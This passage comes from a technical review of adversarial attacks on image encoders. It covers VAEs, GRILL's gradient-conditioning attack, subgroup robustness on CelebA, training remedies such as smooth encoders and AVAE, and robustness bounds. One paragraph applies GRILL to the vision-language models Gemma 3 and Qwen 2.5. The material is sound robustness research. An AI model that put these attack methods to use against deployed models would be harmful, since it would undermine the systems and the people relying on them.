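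They used two attacks, both with a limit on the size of the change. The supervised attack has a target image and minimises a symmetric version of the KL divergence, which averages the divergences in the two directions. The unsupervised attack has no target and pushes the mean code as far as it can from where it started. To make this easier, it treats the encoder as linear near the image:

$$\mu(x+\delta) \approx \mu(x) + A\delta$$

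Here $A$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each number in the code responds to a small change in each pixel. The attack searches for the $\delta$ that $A$ stretches the most, and needs to compute $A$ only once per image. Kos and colleagues had tried an untargeted attack on the code, but it failed because, without a firm limit on the change, the distance could keep growing and the altered images became unreasonable.

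Kuzina and colleagues measured the damage to both the codes and the reconstructed images. For the codes, they used the symmetric divergence between the encoder's distributions for the original and altered images. For the reconstructions, they used a structural similarity index that compares images at several scales and equals 1 when the images are identical.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the two measures gave conflicting results. As β increased, the attacks moved the codes less, which suggests greater robustness. But the altered images' reconstructions were still closer to the target's than to the original's, and the inputs looked no more distorted than at lower β. The codes may have moved less mostly because of a change in scale. The average divergence from the prior fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10, so the distributions for different images probably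 overlapped more, and a smaller shift was enough to move between them. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) is more positive about methods of this kind, though it also reports worse reconstructions.

The attacks on NVAE used 15 faces from CelebA with three targets each. When the attack aimed only at the top levels of the code, the altered and original inputs had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, while the similarity of their reconstructions was as low as 0.25. The reconstructed faces took on the target's pose, hairstyle and smile. Widening the attack to eight levels roughly tripled the measured displacement, partly because there were more dimensions to count, but the similarity of the reconstructions rose to 0.46 and they looked less like the target. The size of the displacement in the code is therefore a poor predictor of how much the reconstruction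 will change. NVAE consistently assigned the altered inputs lower probabilities than real photographs, so a system might be able to flag them.

### When the attack runs out of gradient

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *GRILL*, argue that weak attacks have made autoencoders look more robust than they are. A gradient attack works backwards from the output. At each layer it multiplies the gradient by the transpose of that layer's Jacobian, so for $n$ layers

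$$\nabla_x J = A_1^\top A_2^\top \cdots A_n^\top \, \nabla_{\text{out}} J$$

A layer is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest. If a layer has a singular value of 0.000001 in some direction, the gradient's component in that direction shrinks a millionfold at that layer. The attack then makes almost no progress in that direction and may produce only a weak change to the image.

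A layer that shrinks the gradient on its way back also shrinks the effect of the input change on its way forward, so the attacker loses nothing very close to the starting image. But the Jacobian describes a layer only near the current input, and a direction that is flat at first may become steep a few steps later. An attack that measures only changes in the code can also miss directions that the encoder shrinks and the decoder then magnifies.

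The proposed remedy is to maximise a product. Let $\Delta_z$ be the distance between the altered and original codes, and $\Delta_r$ the distance between their reconstructions. The attack maximises $\Delta_z \Delta_r$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla(\Delta_z \Delta_r) = \Delta_z \nabla \Delta_r + \Delta_r \nabla \Delta_z$$

Suppose the decoder is nearly flat, so that $\nabla\Delta_r$ is 0.000001 (treating gradients as single numbers), while $\nabla\Delta_z$ is 2, $\Delta_z$ is 4 and $\Delta_r$ is 0.5. An attack on the reconstruction alone has a gradient of 0.000001. The product $\Delta_r\Delta_z$ has a gradient of about 1, nearly all of it from the term $\Delta_r\nabla\Delta_z$, so an attack on the product can keep moving the code and may reach a region where the decoder is more sensitive.

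The product doesn't help if the reconstruction hasn't changed at all, because its second term contains $\Delta_r$ and so vanishes too. A very small change is usually enough, because GRILL's optimiser, Adam, scales up small gradients. A sum, $\Delta_z + \Delta_r$, would avoid this problem, but Ramanaik and colleagues found that it made a weaker attack.

The ill-conditioned layer may also be inside the encoder. The full method therefore treats the output of every layer as if it were a code. With $\Delta_k$ as the distance between the altered and original images after layer $k$, it maximises

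$$\Delta_r \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Delta_k$$

The gradient of $\Delta_k$ passes back through only the first $k$ layers, so if layer 5 blocks the gradient, $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_4$ still provide gradients.

In their main tests, Ramanaik and colleagues looked for a single perturbation per model that would damage the reconstructions of 2,000 images. The original version of the paper covered four autoencoders. TC-VAE is a relative of the β-VAE that penalises statistical dependence between the numbers in the code, and DiffAE's decoder builds an image by gradually removing noise. The table gives the average Euclidean change in the reconstruction at the largest perturbation budget for each model. The models work on images of different sizes, so the distances are comparable only within a row.

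| Model | Budget | Best older attack | GRILL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.07 | 9.08 | 12.76 | 1.4 |
| TC-VAE | 0.07 | 9.61 | 11.61 | 1.2 |
| NVAE | 0.05 | 8.16 | 60.26 | 7.4 |
| DiffAE | 0.33 | 89.05 | 99.94 | 1.1 |

Several of NVAE's layers have singular values close to zero, and the older attack's gradients cluster around zero while GRILL's are spread much more widely. For NVAE and DiffAE, the attacks used only the encoder because decoding required too much computation, so GRILL's improvement comes from the encoder's layers. Kuzina and colleagues had already damaged NVAE's reconstructions, but they used a separate perturbation for each face and targeted only the top levels of the code. The older attack in the table had to find one perturbation for all images and targeted every level together.

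The evidence that conditioning explains the gains in general is weaker. A revised version of the paper added MAE, an autoencoder that learns by filling in hidden patches of photographs. In that version, GRILL did much better than older attacks on NVAE and DiffAE but roughly matched them on the β-VAE and MAE. The original version treated DiffAE as well-conditioned except for the last layer of its encoder, and cited GRILL's small gain on it as support for the theory. The revision groups DiffAE with the highly ill-conditioned models because of that layer. It is hard to be confident in a pattern based on five models, one of which changed category.

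GRILL also did more damage than older attacks when the autoencoders had a defence that resamples the codes, and on NVAE the defence made little difference. However, GRILL's advantage shrinks at very small perturbation budgets, where people are least likely to notice the change to the input.

Ramanaik and colleagues then tried GRILL on two models that take images and text and produce text, Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (8.3 billion). These have no single short code to attack, so the method used the distances between their internal layers and between their output scores. Both models have extremely ill-conditioned layers and proved vulnerable with budgets of 0.01 to 0.03, or roughly 3 to 8 brightness levels. The results are preliminary, with measurements from 300 samples for Gemma 3 and only examples for Qwen 2.5. Because the attack used the whole model, it can't show how much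 of the vulnerability comes from the image encoder.

### Unequal robustness across groups of faces

An average over all images can hide large differences between them. Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, looked for such differences in CelebA, which labels each face as young or old and as male or female. They trained VAEs with β set to 1, 5 and 10, then attacked 60 random faces from each of the four combinations of age and gender. They perturbed each image to move its code as far as possible and measured how much the reconstruction changed. They used visible perturbations because very small ones left some reconstructions unharmed, which made comparison difficult.

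Old faces were less robust than young ones, as expected given that CelebA contains far fewer of them. But women's faces were less robust than men's, even though CelebA contains more women. Old women, the smallest of the four groups, were the least robust, even at β = 5, the setting at which every group was most robust. The number of training images evidently matters but doesn't fully explain these differences. Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that variety within a group may also matter.

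They then gave the reconstructions to separate classifiers for age and gender. At β = 5, the age classifier correctly classified 90% of the old women from their ordinary reconstructions and 77% from the attacked ones. Its accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points for old men and young women and rose slightly for young men. At β = 1, young women instead had the largest drop, from 90% to 62%. These figures are rough, since the 13-point drop for old women amounts to eight faces.

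Some attacked faces seemed to change group. In several examples at β = 5, a small shift moved an old woman's code close to young women's codes, and the decoder drew a younger face. The attack had no target, so the codes moved towards the majority without an attacker choosing that direction. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests of other encoders, untargeted attacks mostly pushed codes away from everyone else's. Ramanaik and colleagues selected these faces because they appeared to have switched group, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

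## Why training a VAE leaves its encoder unstable

Successful attacks on VAEs don't explain why training leaves their codes so easy to move. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, trace the problem to the ELBO. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ELBO scores the encoder only on the training images.
2. Nothing else in training fixes the codes of the images around them.
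3. A small perturbation produces an image that is not in the training set.
4. The encoder can therefore give the perturbed image almost any code, including one far from the original's.

The first step follows from the mathematics of the ELBO. The second is easier to dispute.

### The missing training signal

Averaged over the training set, the ELBO equals a constant minus a single divergence:

$$D_{KL}\big(\hat\pi(x)\,q(z|x)\,\|\,p(x|z)\,p(z)\big)$$

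Here $\hat\pi(x)$ is the fraction of the training set equal to image $x$. The divergence compares image-code pairs made by picking a training image and encoding it with pairs made by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it. For any image outside the training set, $\hat\pi(x)$ is zero, so the encoder's output for that image does not affect the divergence.

Cemgil and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny VAE that has a finite number of possible inputs and codes, both arranged in a circle. The encoder is a table, in which each input $i$ has its own centre $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. If input $i$ occurs $s_i$ times among $L$ training examples, the average ELBO is

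$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{L} \sum_j q(j|i)\,\log\frac{p(i|j)\,p(j)}{q(j|i)}$$

Suppose inputs 1, 2 and 3 occur 5, 0 and 3 times. Input 2 has zero weight in the ELBO, so the gradients for $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ are zero, and both keep the arbitrary values they had before training. Input 2 can therefore have a code on the opposite side of the circle from input 1's, even if the two inputs are nearly identical. In the trained model, neighbouring inputs did have very different codes, even though the model fitted the data well overall.

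Collecting more data would fill some of the gaps, but probably not the ones an attacker would exploit. A camera hardly ever produces a photograph overlaid with an attacker's noise pattern, so even an enormous collection would lack such images. This reasoning doesn't depend on the VAE's prior or its noisy codes, so it may apply to other encoders too.

### Why the decoder is smooth

The decoder in the tiny model turned out quite differently, with nearby codes producing similar inputs. This is a little surprising, because when all codes are equally likely, shuffling which code produces which input would not change the probability that the model assigns to any input.

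Cemgil and colleagues explain the smoothness by the encoder's noise. During training, the decoder receives many codes drawn from the cloud for a single image $x$, and it has to rebuild the same image from all of them. If every reconstruction comes within a distance $E$ of the image, any two reconstructions are within $2E$ of each other:

$$\|g(z_a) - g(z_b)\| \le \|g(z_a) - x\| + \|x - g(z_b)\| \le 2E$$

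With 64 dimensions and a spread of 0.1 in each, two codes drawn from the same cloud are typically about 1.1 apart, so the decoder's output can't change much over a region of roughly that size. The divergence term in the ELBO also penalizes very narrow clouds, and together the clouds cover much of the space of codes. The encoder has no equivalent training, because it receives each training image without noise.

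This argument is about typical pairs of codes, so it doesn't rule out occasional sharp changes in the decoder's output. Still, the attacks on CelebA faces support it. The reconstructions of attacked images were almost always plausible faces, and in one example the face clearly belonged to a different person. This suggests that the encoder had produced the code of another face, not that the decoder had turned a slight shift in the code into a large change in the image. Realistic generated images are weak evidence of a good encoder, because generating an image from a random code uses only the decoder.

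### A neural network is not a lookup table

One objection is that real encoders use the same weights for every image, not separate parameters for each, so fitting one training image also changes the codes of its neighbours. Codes outside the training set also can't be arbitrary, because a head could not then classify new images, and Cemgil and colleagues' head on plain VAE codes classified most clean test digits correctly.

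Two encoders that give the same codes to all the training images get the same ELBO, however much they differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the optimiser. These may favour functions that are smooth on average, which would explain why random noise does little harm, but they need not favour functions that are stable in their worst direction. This weaker version of the argument therefore shows that the ELBO permits an unstable encoder, but experiments are needed to show that training produces one.

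In practice, sharing weights hasn't been enough to make the encoder stable. Cemgil and colleagues found that VAE codes were fragile with both a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one, although the convolutional network did somewhat better. Sinha and Dieng likewise note in *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders* (2021) that a VAE's encoder gives different codes to an image and to a transformed version with the same meaning.

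### Training on the worst nearby image

If the problem is a missing training signal, supplying one should help. Cemgil and colleagues do this with what they call a smooth encoder. For each training image, PGD searches within the budget for the altered image whose cloud of codes is furthest from the original's. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving probability from one cloud to the other. For bell-shaped clouds with independent dimensions, its square is

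$$W^2 = \sum_j \Big[(\mu_j - \mu'_j)^2 + (\sigma_j - \sigma'_j)^2\Big]$$

Training then adds a penalty based on a smoothed version of this distance. The decoder never has to reconstruct the altered image, so its objective doesn't change.

To test the method, they froze each encoder and trained ordinary linear heads to recognise 17 attributes of CelebA faces. They then attacked the heads with a budget of 0.1, using 100 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts. Adversarial accuracy fell to 0.0% on all 17 tasks with plain VAE codes, and ranged from 0.6% to 86.5% with the smooth encoder.

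The table shows nine of the tasks, along with the ratio of the more common answer to the rarer one, taken from *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017). This ratio helps to explain the range.

| Attribute | Common : rare answer | Clean accuracy, VAE | Clean accuracy, smooth encoder | Adversarial accuracy, smooth encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43 : 1 | 97.8% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
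| Mustache | 24 : 1 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| Necklace | 7 : 1 | 86.2% | 88.0% | 78.9% |
| Straight hair | 4 : 1 | 79.1% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 14 : 1 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Wavy hair | 2 : 1 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Smiling | 1 : 1 | 82.7% | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 1 : 1 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 0.7% |
| Lipstick | 1 : 1 | 79.2% | 80.3% | 0.6% |

Of the 17 tasks, only the three that stayed near 1% have two answers that are about equally common. A head that answered "not bald" for every face would be right about 98% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. The real head's clean accuracy was no higher, so its 86.5% accuracy under attack is poor evidence that it can still recognise bald people. The same is true for straight hair, where always giving the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time.

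Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the heads on plain VAE codes had the same ratios and still fell to zero. It probably works together with the smoother codes. A linear head computes a score $w \cdot z + b$ and changes its answer when the score crosses zero, so an attack has to move the code by at least

$$\frac{|w \cdot z + b|}{\|w\|}$$

All 17 heads use the same codes, and smoothing reduces how far an attacker can move those codes. If an attribute is rare, most faces probably lie far on the "no" side of the decision boundary, so the attack no longer reaches it. When the answers are balanced and clean accuracy is only about 80%, many faces probably lie close to the boundary, where even a small movement is enough to change the answer. Eyeglasses don't fit this pattern well, so other factors must matter too.

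Some of the remaining failures may not be encoder errors, because a budget of 0.1 allows visible changes that an encoder arguably should respond to. In one attack on the smooth encoder's mustache head, the perturbation drew a beard on the face, and the reconstruction also had a beard and mustache.

The smooth encoder is a fairly weak test of the diagnosis, because it penalises almost exactly the movement that the attacker exploits and so would probably help whatever the original cause. In a more informative control experiment, Cemgil and colleagues trained smooth encoders on random nearby images instead of the worst ones, and this brought only limited improvement. If the trouble were simply a lack of nearby training images, random ones should have helped more. The encoder seems to lack constraints in a few harmful directions, which random changes almost never hit.

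### Encoding the VAE's own images

In their follow-up paper, *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), Cemgil and colleagues point out another gap in VAE training. Decoding a sampled code $z$ into an image and encoding that image should give a new code, $z'$, close to $z$, but the ELBO doesn't ensure this, because the generated image isn't in the training set. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit with an ordinary VAE, the images drifted away from the original.

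A linear model shows what should happen. Let the decoder be $g(z) = Wz$, plus pixel noise with variance $v$. The exact encoder for this decoder has the mean

$$f(x) = (W^\top W + vI)^{-1} W^\top x$$

If the code is a single number and $W^\top W = 4$, decoding $z$ and then encoding the resulting image gives $z' = \frac{4}{4+v}\,z$. This is $0.8z$ when $v = 1$ and $0.998z$ when $v = 0.01$, so the encoder almost exactly undoes the decoder when there is little noise.

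*Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves a similar result for nonlinear decoders. As the decoder's noise shrinks to zero, the best mean code for an image approaches the code that the decoder maps to that image. So a consistent encoder is possible, but the proof optimizes the code for each image separately. Ordinary training optimizes codes only for the training images, so it is not guaranteed to produce the consistent encoder.

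The follow-up paper's remedy, the AVAE, adds the missing check. Training encodes an image, draws a code $z$ from the resulting cloud, decodes it and encodes the result to get $z'$. An extra term rewards a small distance between the two codes:

$$\log p(z'|z) = -\frac{\|z' - \rho z\|^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} + \text{constant}$$

The setting $\rho$ controls how closely they must agree. In the main experiments it was 0.975, which allows $z'$ a spread of about 0.22 in each dimension. A further term stops the encoder's distributions from becoming too narrow. The encoder is trained without adversarial attacks.

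The next table gives digit classification results on ColorMNIST, a set of artificially coloured MNIST digits. The ten digits are about equally common, so class imbalance can't inflate the scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Encoder training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Squared reconstruction error | FID | Training time |
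|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1369.2 | 12.44 | × 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 1372.5 | 13.01 | × 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 1374.9 | 11.72 | × 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1371.9 | 15.46 | × 1.5 |
| Plain VAE, then trained on its own images | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1379.3 | 12.44 | × 1.5 |

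The smooth encoder trained at a perturbation budget of 0.1 is nearly useless at 0.2, which fits the idea that codes are stable only where training has constrained them. The AVAE's accuracy falls more gradually, perhaps because its training isn't tied to a particular budget.

The last row is the best evidence for the diagnosis. Cemgil and colleagues took a trained VAE, kept its decoder fixed and trained the encoder further using only images from that decoder. This raised adversarial accuracy at 0.1 from 5.8% to 72.8%, without using new data or attacks in training. The same decoder was therefore compatible with a much more stable encoder, which ordinary training had failed to find.

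It is less clear why consistency should produce robustness. A reviewer of Cemgil and colleagues' follow-up paper objected that an attacked image may not look like anything the decoder would generate, so an encoder that gives good codes for generated images is not guaranteed to do so for attacked images.

An encoder can recover the right code from every image its decoder can produce and still be unstable. Suppose images have two pixels, the decoder turns a code $z$ into the image $(z, 0)$, and the encoder computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 1000x_2$. The encoder maps $(z, 0)$ back to $z$, but if an attacker changes the second pixel by 0.01, the code moves by 10.

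The AVAE's success must therefore depend on more than consistency. Perhaps the decoder leaves out fine detail when it rebuilds a training image. Training the encoder to give the image and its reconstruction similar codes would then teach it to ignore some of that detail, including patterns an attacker could use.

The AVAE's scores may also be somewhat too high, because the follow-up paper used a weaker attack. It ran PGD for 40 steps on ColorMNIST and 20 on CelebA, while the first paper ran it for 100 and found that weaker attacks typically left accuracy much higher. On CelebA, the AVAE struggled with balanced tasks, much as the smooth encoder did. Its adversarial accuracy was 89.8% for mustaches and 71.7% for eyeglasses, but only 3.0% for smiling, 5.4% for gender and 6.5% for lipstick.

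### The cost of a more stable encoder

The AVAE's reconstructions were slightly worse than the plain VAE's, with squared error 0.2% higher on ColorMNIST and 1% higher on CelebA. Its FID was about a quarter higher on ColorMNIST but slightly lower on CelebA (97.92 versus 99.86), although the paper's text reports an increase in every experiment. Cemgil and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints on the encoder reduce quality, but they don't know whether this is unavoidable. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), adversarial training of a VAE improved both robustness and image quality, so the loss may be avoidable.

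The AVAE's loss of clean accuracy on CelebA is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the codes. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 78.5% for smiling, from 87.6% to 82.6% for gender and from 84.5% to 80.4% for lipstick. The encoder may have become more stable partly by discarding information about the face. However, the method does not always reduce clean accuracy, which rose for ColorMNIST digits.

### The most damaging direction

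The ELBO argument doesn't identify which small change will do the most harm. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, answer this for very small changes. They write a code drawn from the encoder's cloud as $\mu(x) + \epsilon \odot \sigma(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the mean and the spread, a small input change $\delta$ moves the code by an average squared distance of

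$$\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

The terms that mix the two Jacobians disappear because the noise averages to zero. The matrix $G$, called the encoder's pullback metric, measures the distance between two nearby images by how far apart the encoder places their codes.

An attacker with a fixed Euclidean budget wants the $\delta$ of that length that makes $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ largest. Setting the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget, gives

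$$G\,\delta = \lambda\,\delta$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $G$, and the one with the largest eigenvalue is the most damaging direction. A change of length 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 400 moves the code by 2, but along one with eigenvalue 1 it moves the code by only 0.1. The square root of the largest eigenvalue is effectively the encoder's Lipschitz constant near that image. When the spread is the same for all images, the most damaging direction is also the one that Kuzina and colleagues' untargeted attack looks for.

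Khan and Storkey found that a single step in this direction drastically changed the reconstructions of MNIST digits, clothing images and CelebA faces, while the inputs looked almost the same. Their result covers only small changes with limited Euclidean norm. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best attack usually changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, which is a different direction.

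Khan and Storkey also trained 50 β-VAEs on each of two datasets, with β between 0.01 and 10. Larger values of β gave smaller top eigenvalues. Some of this decrease may only reflect the codes of all images moving closer together, as probably happened in Kuzina and colleagues' experiments. Khan and Storkey report that damaging the reconstructions also took larger steps when β was larger. However, their formula multiplies each step by the eigenvalue, so the same nominal step may change the image less when β is large.

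Their second measure of robustness, the entropy $-\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$, is harder to interpret. For eigenvalues that add up to 1, a high value means that sensitivity is spread evenly across directions, but they take it to mean that a few directions are much more sensitive than the rest. Two equal eigenvalues of 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06.

Khan and Storkey explain the instability differently from Cemgil and colleagues. Good reconstruction favours a narrow distribution of codes for each input, while the prior favours broad distributions that fill the space. The compromise leaves regions with few or no codes, where the decoder has little training. An attack can push a code into one of these regions. This could account for badly corrupted reconstructions, but it doesn't explain why a small input change moves the code so far. It also fits poorly with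 the plausible faces that Cemgil and colleagues got from attacked images.

Their proposed repair is nonetheless relevant to both explanations. It blends pairs of training images and trains the encoder to give each blend the corresponding mixture of the two codes:

$$f\big(\alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j\big) \approx \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha) z_j$$

The decoder learns to reconstruct the blended image from the mixed code. This training reduced the largest eigenvalue on both MNIST and the clothing images. It fills gaps in the space of codes, as Khan and Storkey intended, but it also trains the encoder on images between the original ones, which provides the signal that the ELBO lacks. Khan and Storkey did not test heads on the resulting codes.

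### How encoder noise affects robustness

The noise in a VAE's codes may offer some protection. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier studies found VAEs more robust than autoencoders without noise. Because a VAE's output is random, the paper defines robustness in terms of probability. A VAE is $r$-robust to a perturbation if the perturbed image's reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within a distance $r$ of the reconstruction from the original image's mean code. The robustness margin, $R$, is the largest Euclidean norm up to which the VAE is $r$-robust to every perturbation.

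For small perturbations, and assuming that the attack affects only the mean of the cloud, they prove that

$$R \ge \frac{\min_j \sigma_j \;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu\|_F}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction of the unaltered image falls within $r$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a number of standard deviations, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, an overall measure of how strongly the mean code responds to the input. The assumption about the mean seems reasonable because attacks on the mean caused most of the damage in their experiments.

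More noise widens the cloud, and if a perturbation shifts the cloud by much less than its width, the decoder receives much the same codes as before. But noise also makes ordinary reconstruction less reliable. With a smallest spread of 0.1, a $p$ of 0.9 and a Jacobian norm of 2, the guaranteed margin is about 0.064. Doubling the spread would double the margin if $p$ stayed the same. If the doubling also lowered $p$ to 0.6, the margin would shrink to about 0.025, and if it lowered $p$ below 0.5, the VAE would not be $r$-robust even without an attack.

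Camuto and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's spread. As the constant grew, the measured margin increased and attacks did less damage. A larger β had a similar effect, because it widened the clouds and reduced the Jacobian, but too large a β ruined the reconstructions. They also penalised the Jacobian directly, but this made the VAE worse at generating images.

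A later bound treats noise only as a cost. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) assumes that the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most $a$ and the encoder's mean one of at most $b$. With a fixed spread $\sigma$, the chance that the reconstructions of the altered and original images are within $r$ of each other is at least

$$1 - \frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\delta\|^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2\big)}{r^2}$$

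If $a$, $b$ and $\|\delta\|$ are all 1 and $r$ is 4, increasing $\|\sigma\|$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the guaranteed probability from 87.5% to about 69%. The two results are compatible. The later one compares two noisy reconstructions, which noise can separate even without an attack, and its limit on the decoder already rules out the abrupt changes that noise would help smooth. Both are also lower bounds, so a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a less robust model.

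The noise matters much less for heads. Cemgil and colleagues' heads used only the mean code, so a head could receive different codes for two images even when their clouds overlapped almost completely. The noise then gives no direct protection, and the head's answer depends on how far the mean moves and in which direction.

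## Evidence from encoders that are not VAEs

Neither the ELBO nor training on labels constrains the codes of the images around each training image, and matching two views of an image mainly constrains how the code responds to changes like cropping and recolouring. Other encoders may therefore be as unstable as the VAE's. Researchers have attacked many of them, but few have measured normalised displacement, the subject of the general claim's first premise. Most report the accuracy of a classifier that uses the code, which is less direct evidence.

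### Supervised encoders

Sabour and colleagues produced the clearest early result on codes themselves. They used CaffeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and took the 4,096 numbers from the layer just before the class scores as the code. They ran latent matching on pairs of unrelated images, allowing pixel changes of up to 10 brightness levels.

On average, the attack reduced the distance between the two codes to 12% of its original value. A budget of 5 levels reduced it to 32%, and a budget of 25 levels to 5%. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the target had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. With GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier, this happened in 87 of 100 pairs. Although the attack did not use labels, CaffeNet never gave an altered image its original label, and it chose the target's class 95 times out of 100.

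Sabour and colleagues also found that the attacked codes looked normal. When they fitted a Gaussian to the codes around each target, the attacked code fitted it about as well as the codes of nearby real images did. Attacks aimed only at producing a wrong label gave codes that fitted much worse. A detector that flags unusual codes might therefore catch an attack on the label but miss one that matches the target's code.

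One popular explanation of adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny pixel changes add up. To test this, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original image and used that to search for pixel changes that would make the image's code match the target code. The changes they found never removed more than about 20% of the distance between the two codes. A linear approximation may be enough to find a direction that moves the code, but it evidently isn't enough to move the code to a chosen place.

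They also attacked an untrained copy of CaffeNet with random weights. With weights drawn in the usual way, 26% of the distance remained at 10 levels. With random orthogonal weights, which preserve distances better from layer to layer, 12% remained, the same as for the trained network. An untrained network's codes carry little meaning, so matching them does no harm, but the result suggests that some of the fragility comes from the network's design.

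The attack worked on some handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, but for others the budget had to be so large that traces of the target became visible. It also often stopped short of the target's representation on a version of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. Tabacof and colleagues found VAEs of digits much harder to attack than VAEs of house numbers, so the type of image seems to matter however the encoder was trained.

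Face recognition offers a second supervised example. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked a network trained on labelled photographs of 2,622 people. They altered pictures of twelve people, six of whom were not in the training data, and tried to get each one recognised as every other person in the collection. One version of the attack moved the picture's code towards the average code of the target person. They did not limit the size of the change but stopped after 500 steps, beyond which the changes usually became highly visible. For each of the twelve, attacks on the network's own classifier failed for only 41 to 45 of the roughly 2,620 targets. Systems that compared the codes by distance were even easier to fool.

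### Eight encoders with the same network design

These two studies show that supervised encoders can be fragile, but not whether they are more or less fragile than other encoders. Çağatan and colleagues attacked eight encoders that can be compared because they share one design (ResNet-50, with 23.5 million parameters). One was trained with labels and the other seven without. Of those seven, SimCLR and MoCoV3 are contrastive, BYOL and DINO use self-distillation, SwAV groups images into clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg keep the numbers in the code uncorrelated to avoid giving every image the same code.

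Of the 34 attacks they ran on ImageNet, 18 compute a separate change for each image and 16 add one fixed pattern to every image. The table gives their results with frozen encoders, listing the clean score and then the average score under attack. The column for other datasets covers classification with linear heads on collections such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of cars, food and flowers.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Other datasets | Segmentation | Detecting people |
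|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 78.7 → 36.6 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 79.9 → 37.7 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
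| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that encoders trained without labels are generally more robust in classification. On datasets other than ImageNet, all seven beat the supervised encoder under attack, though SwAV did so by only about a point. The evidence from ImageNet is weaker, since four of the seven beat the supervised encoder and three did slightly worse. The gap also narrowed when the researchers trained the whole encoder further for each new dataset instead of freezing it.

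The advantage nearly disappeared in the other two tasks. In segmentation, every encoder lost about three quarters of its score. In detection, the supervised encoder did better than three of the others. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on these tasks mainly exploit the large networks on top of the encoder. That would explain why the choice of encoder made so little difference, but the result would be the same if the encoders were equally fragile.

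### Why the averages look so high

The supervised encoder's attacked accuracy of 34.5% is an average that includes many weak attacks, so it doesn't show that the encoder withstands attack about a third of the time. Suppose one encoder keeps 70% accuracy when the attacker may change a single pixel and 0% under PGD, while another keeps 35% under both. Their averages are the same, but anyone who can run PGD defeats the first encoder completely. Adding more weak attacks to the list would raise the first encoder's average without making it safer.

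The full ImageNet results show how much the attack matters.

| Attack | Supervised | MoCoV3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Change of one pixel | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget 0.25 | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget 1 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
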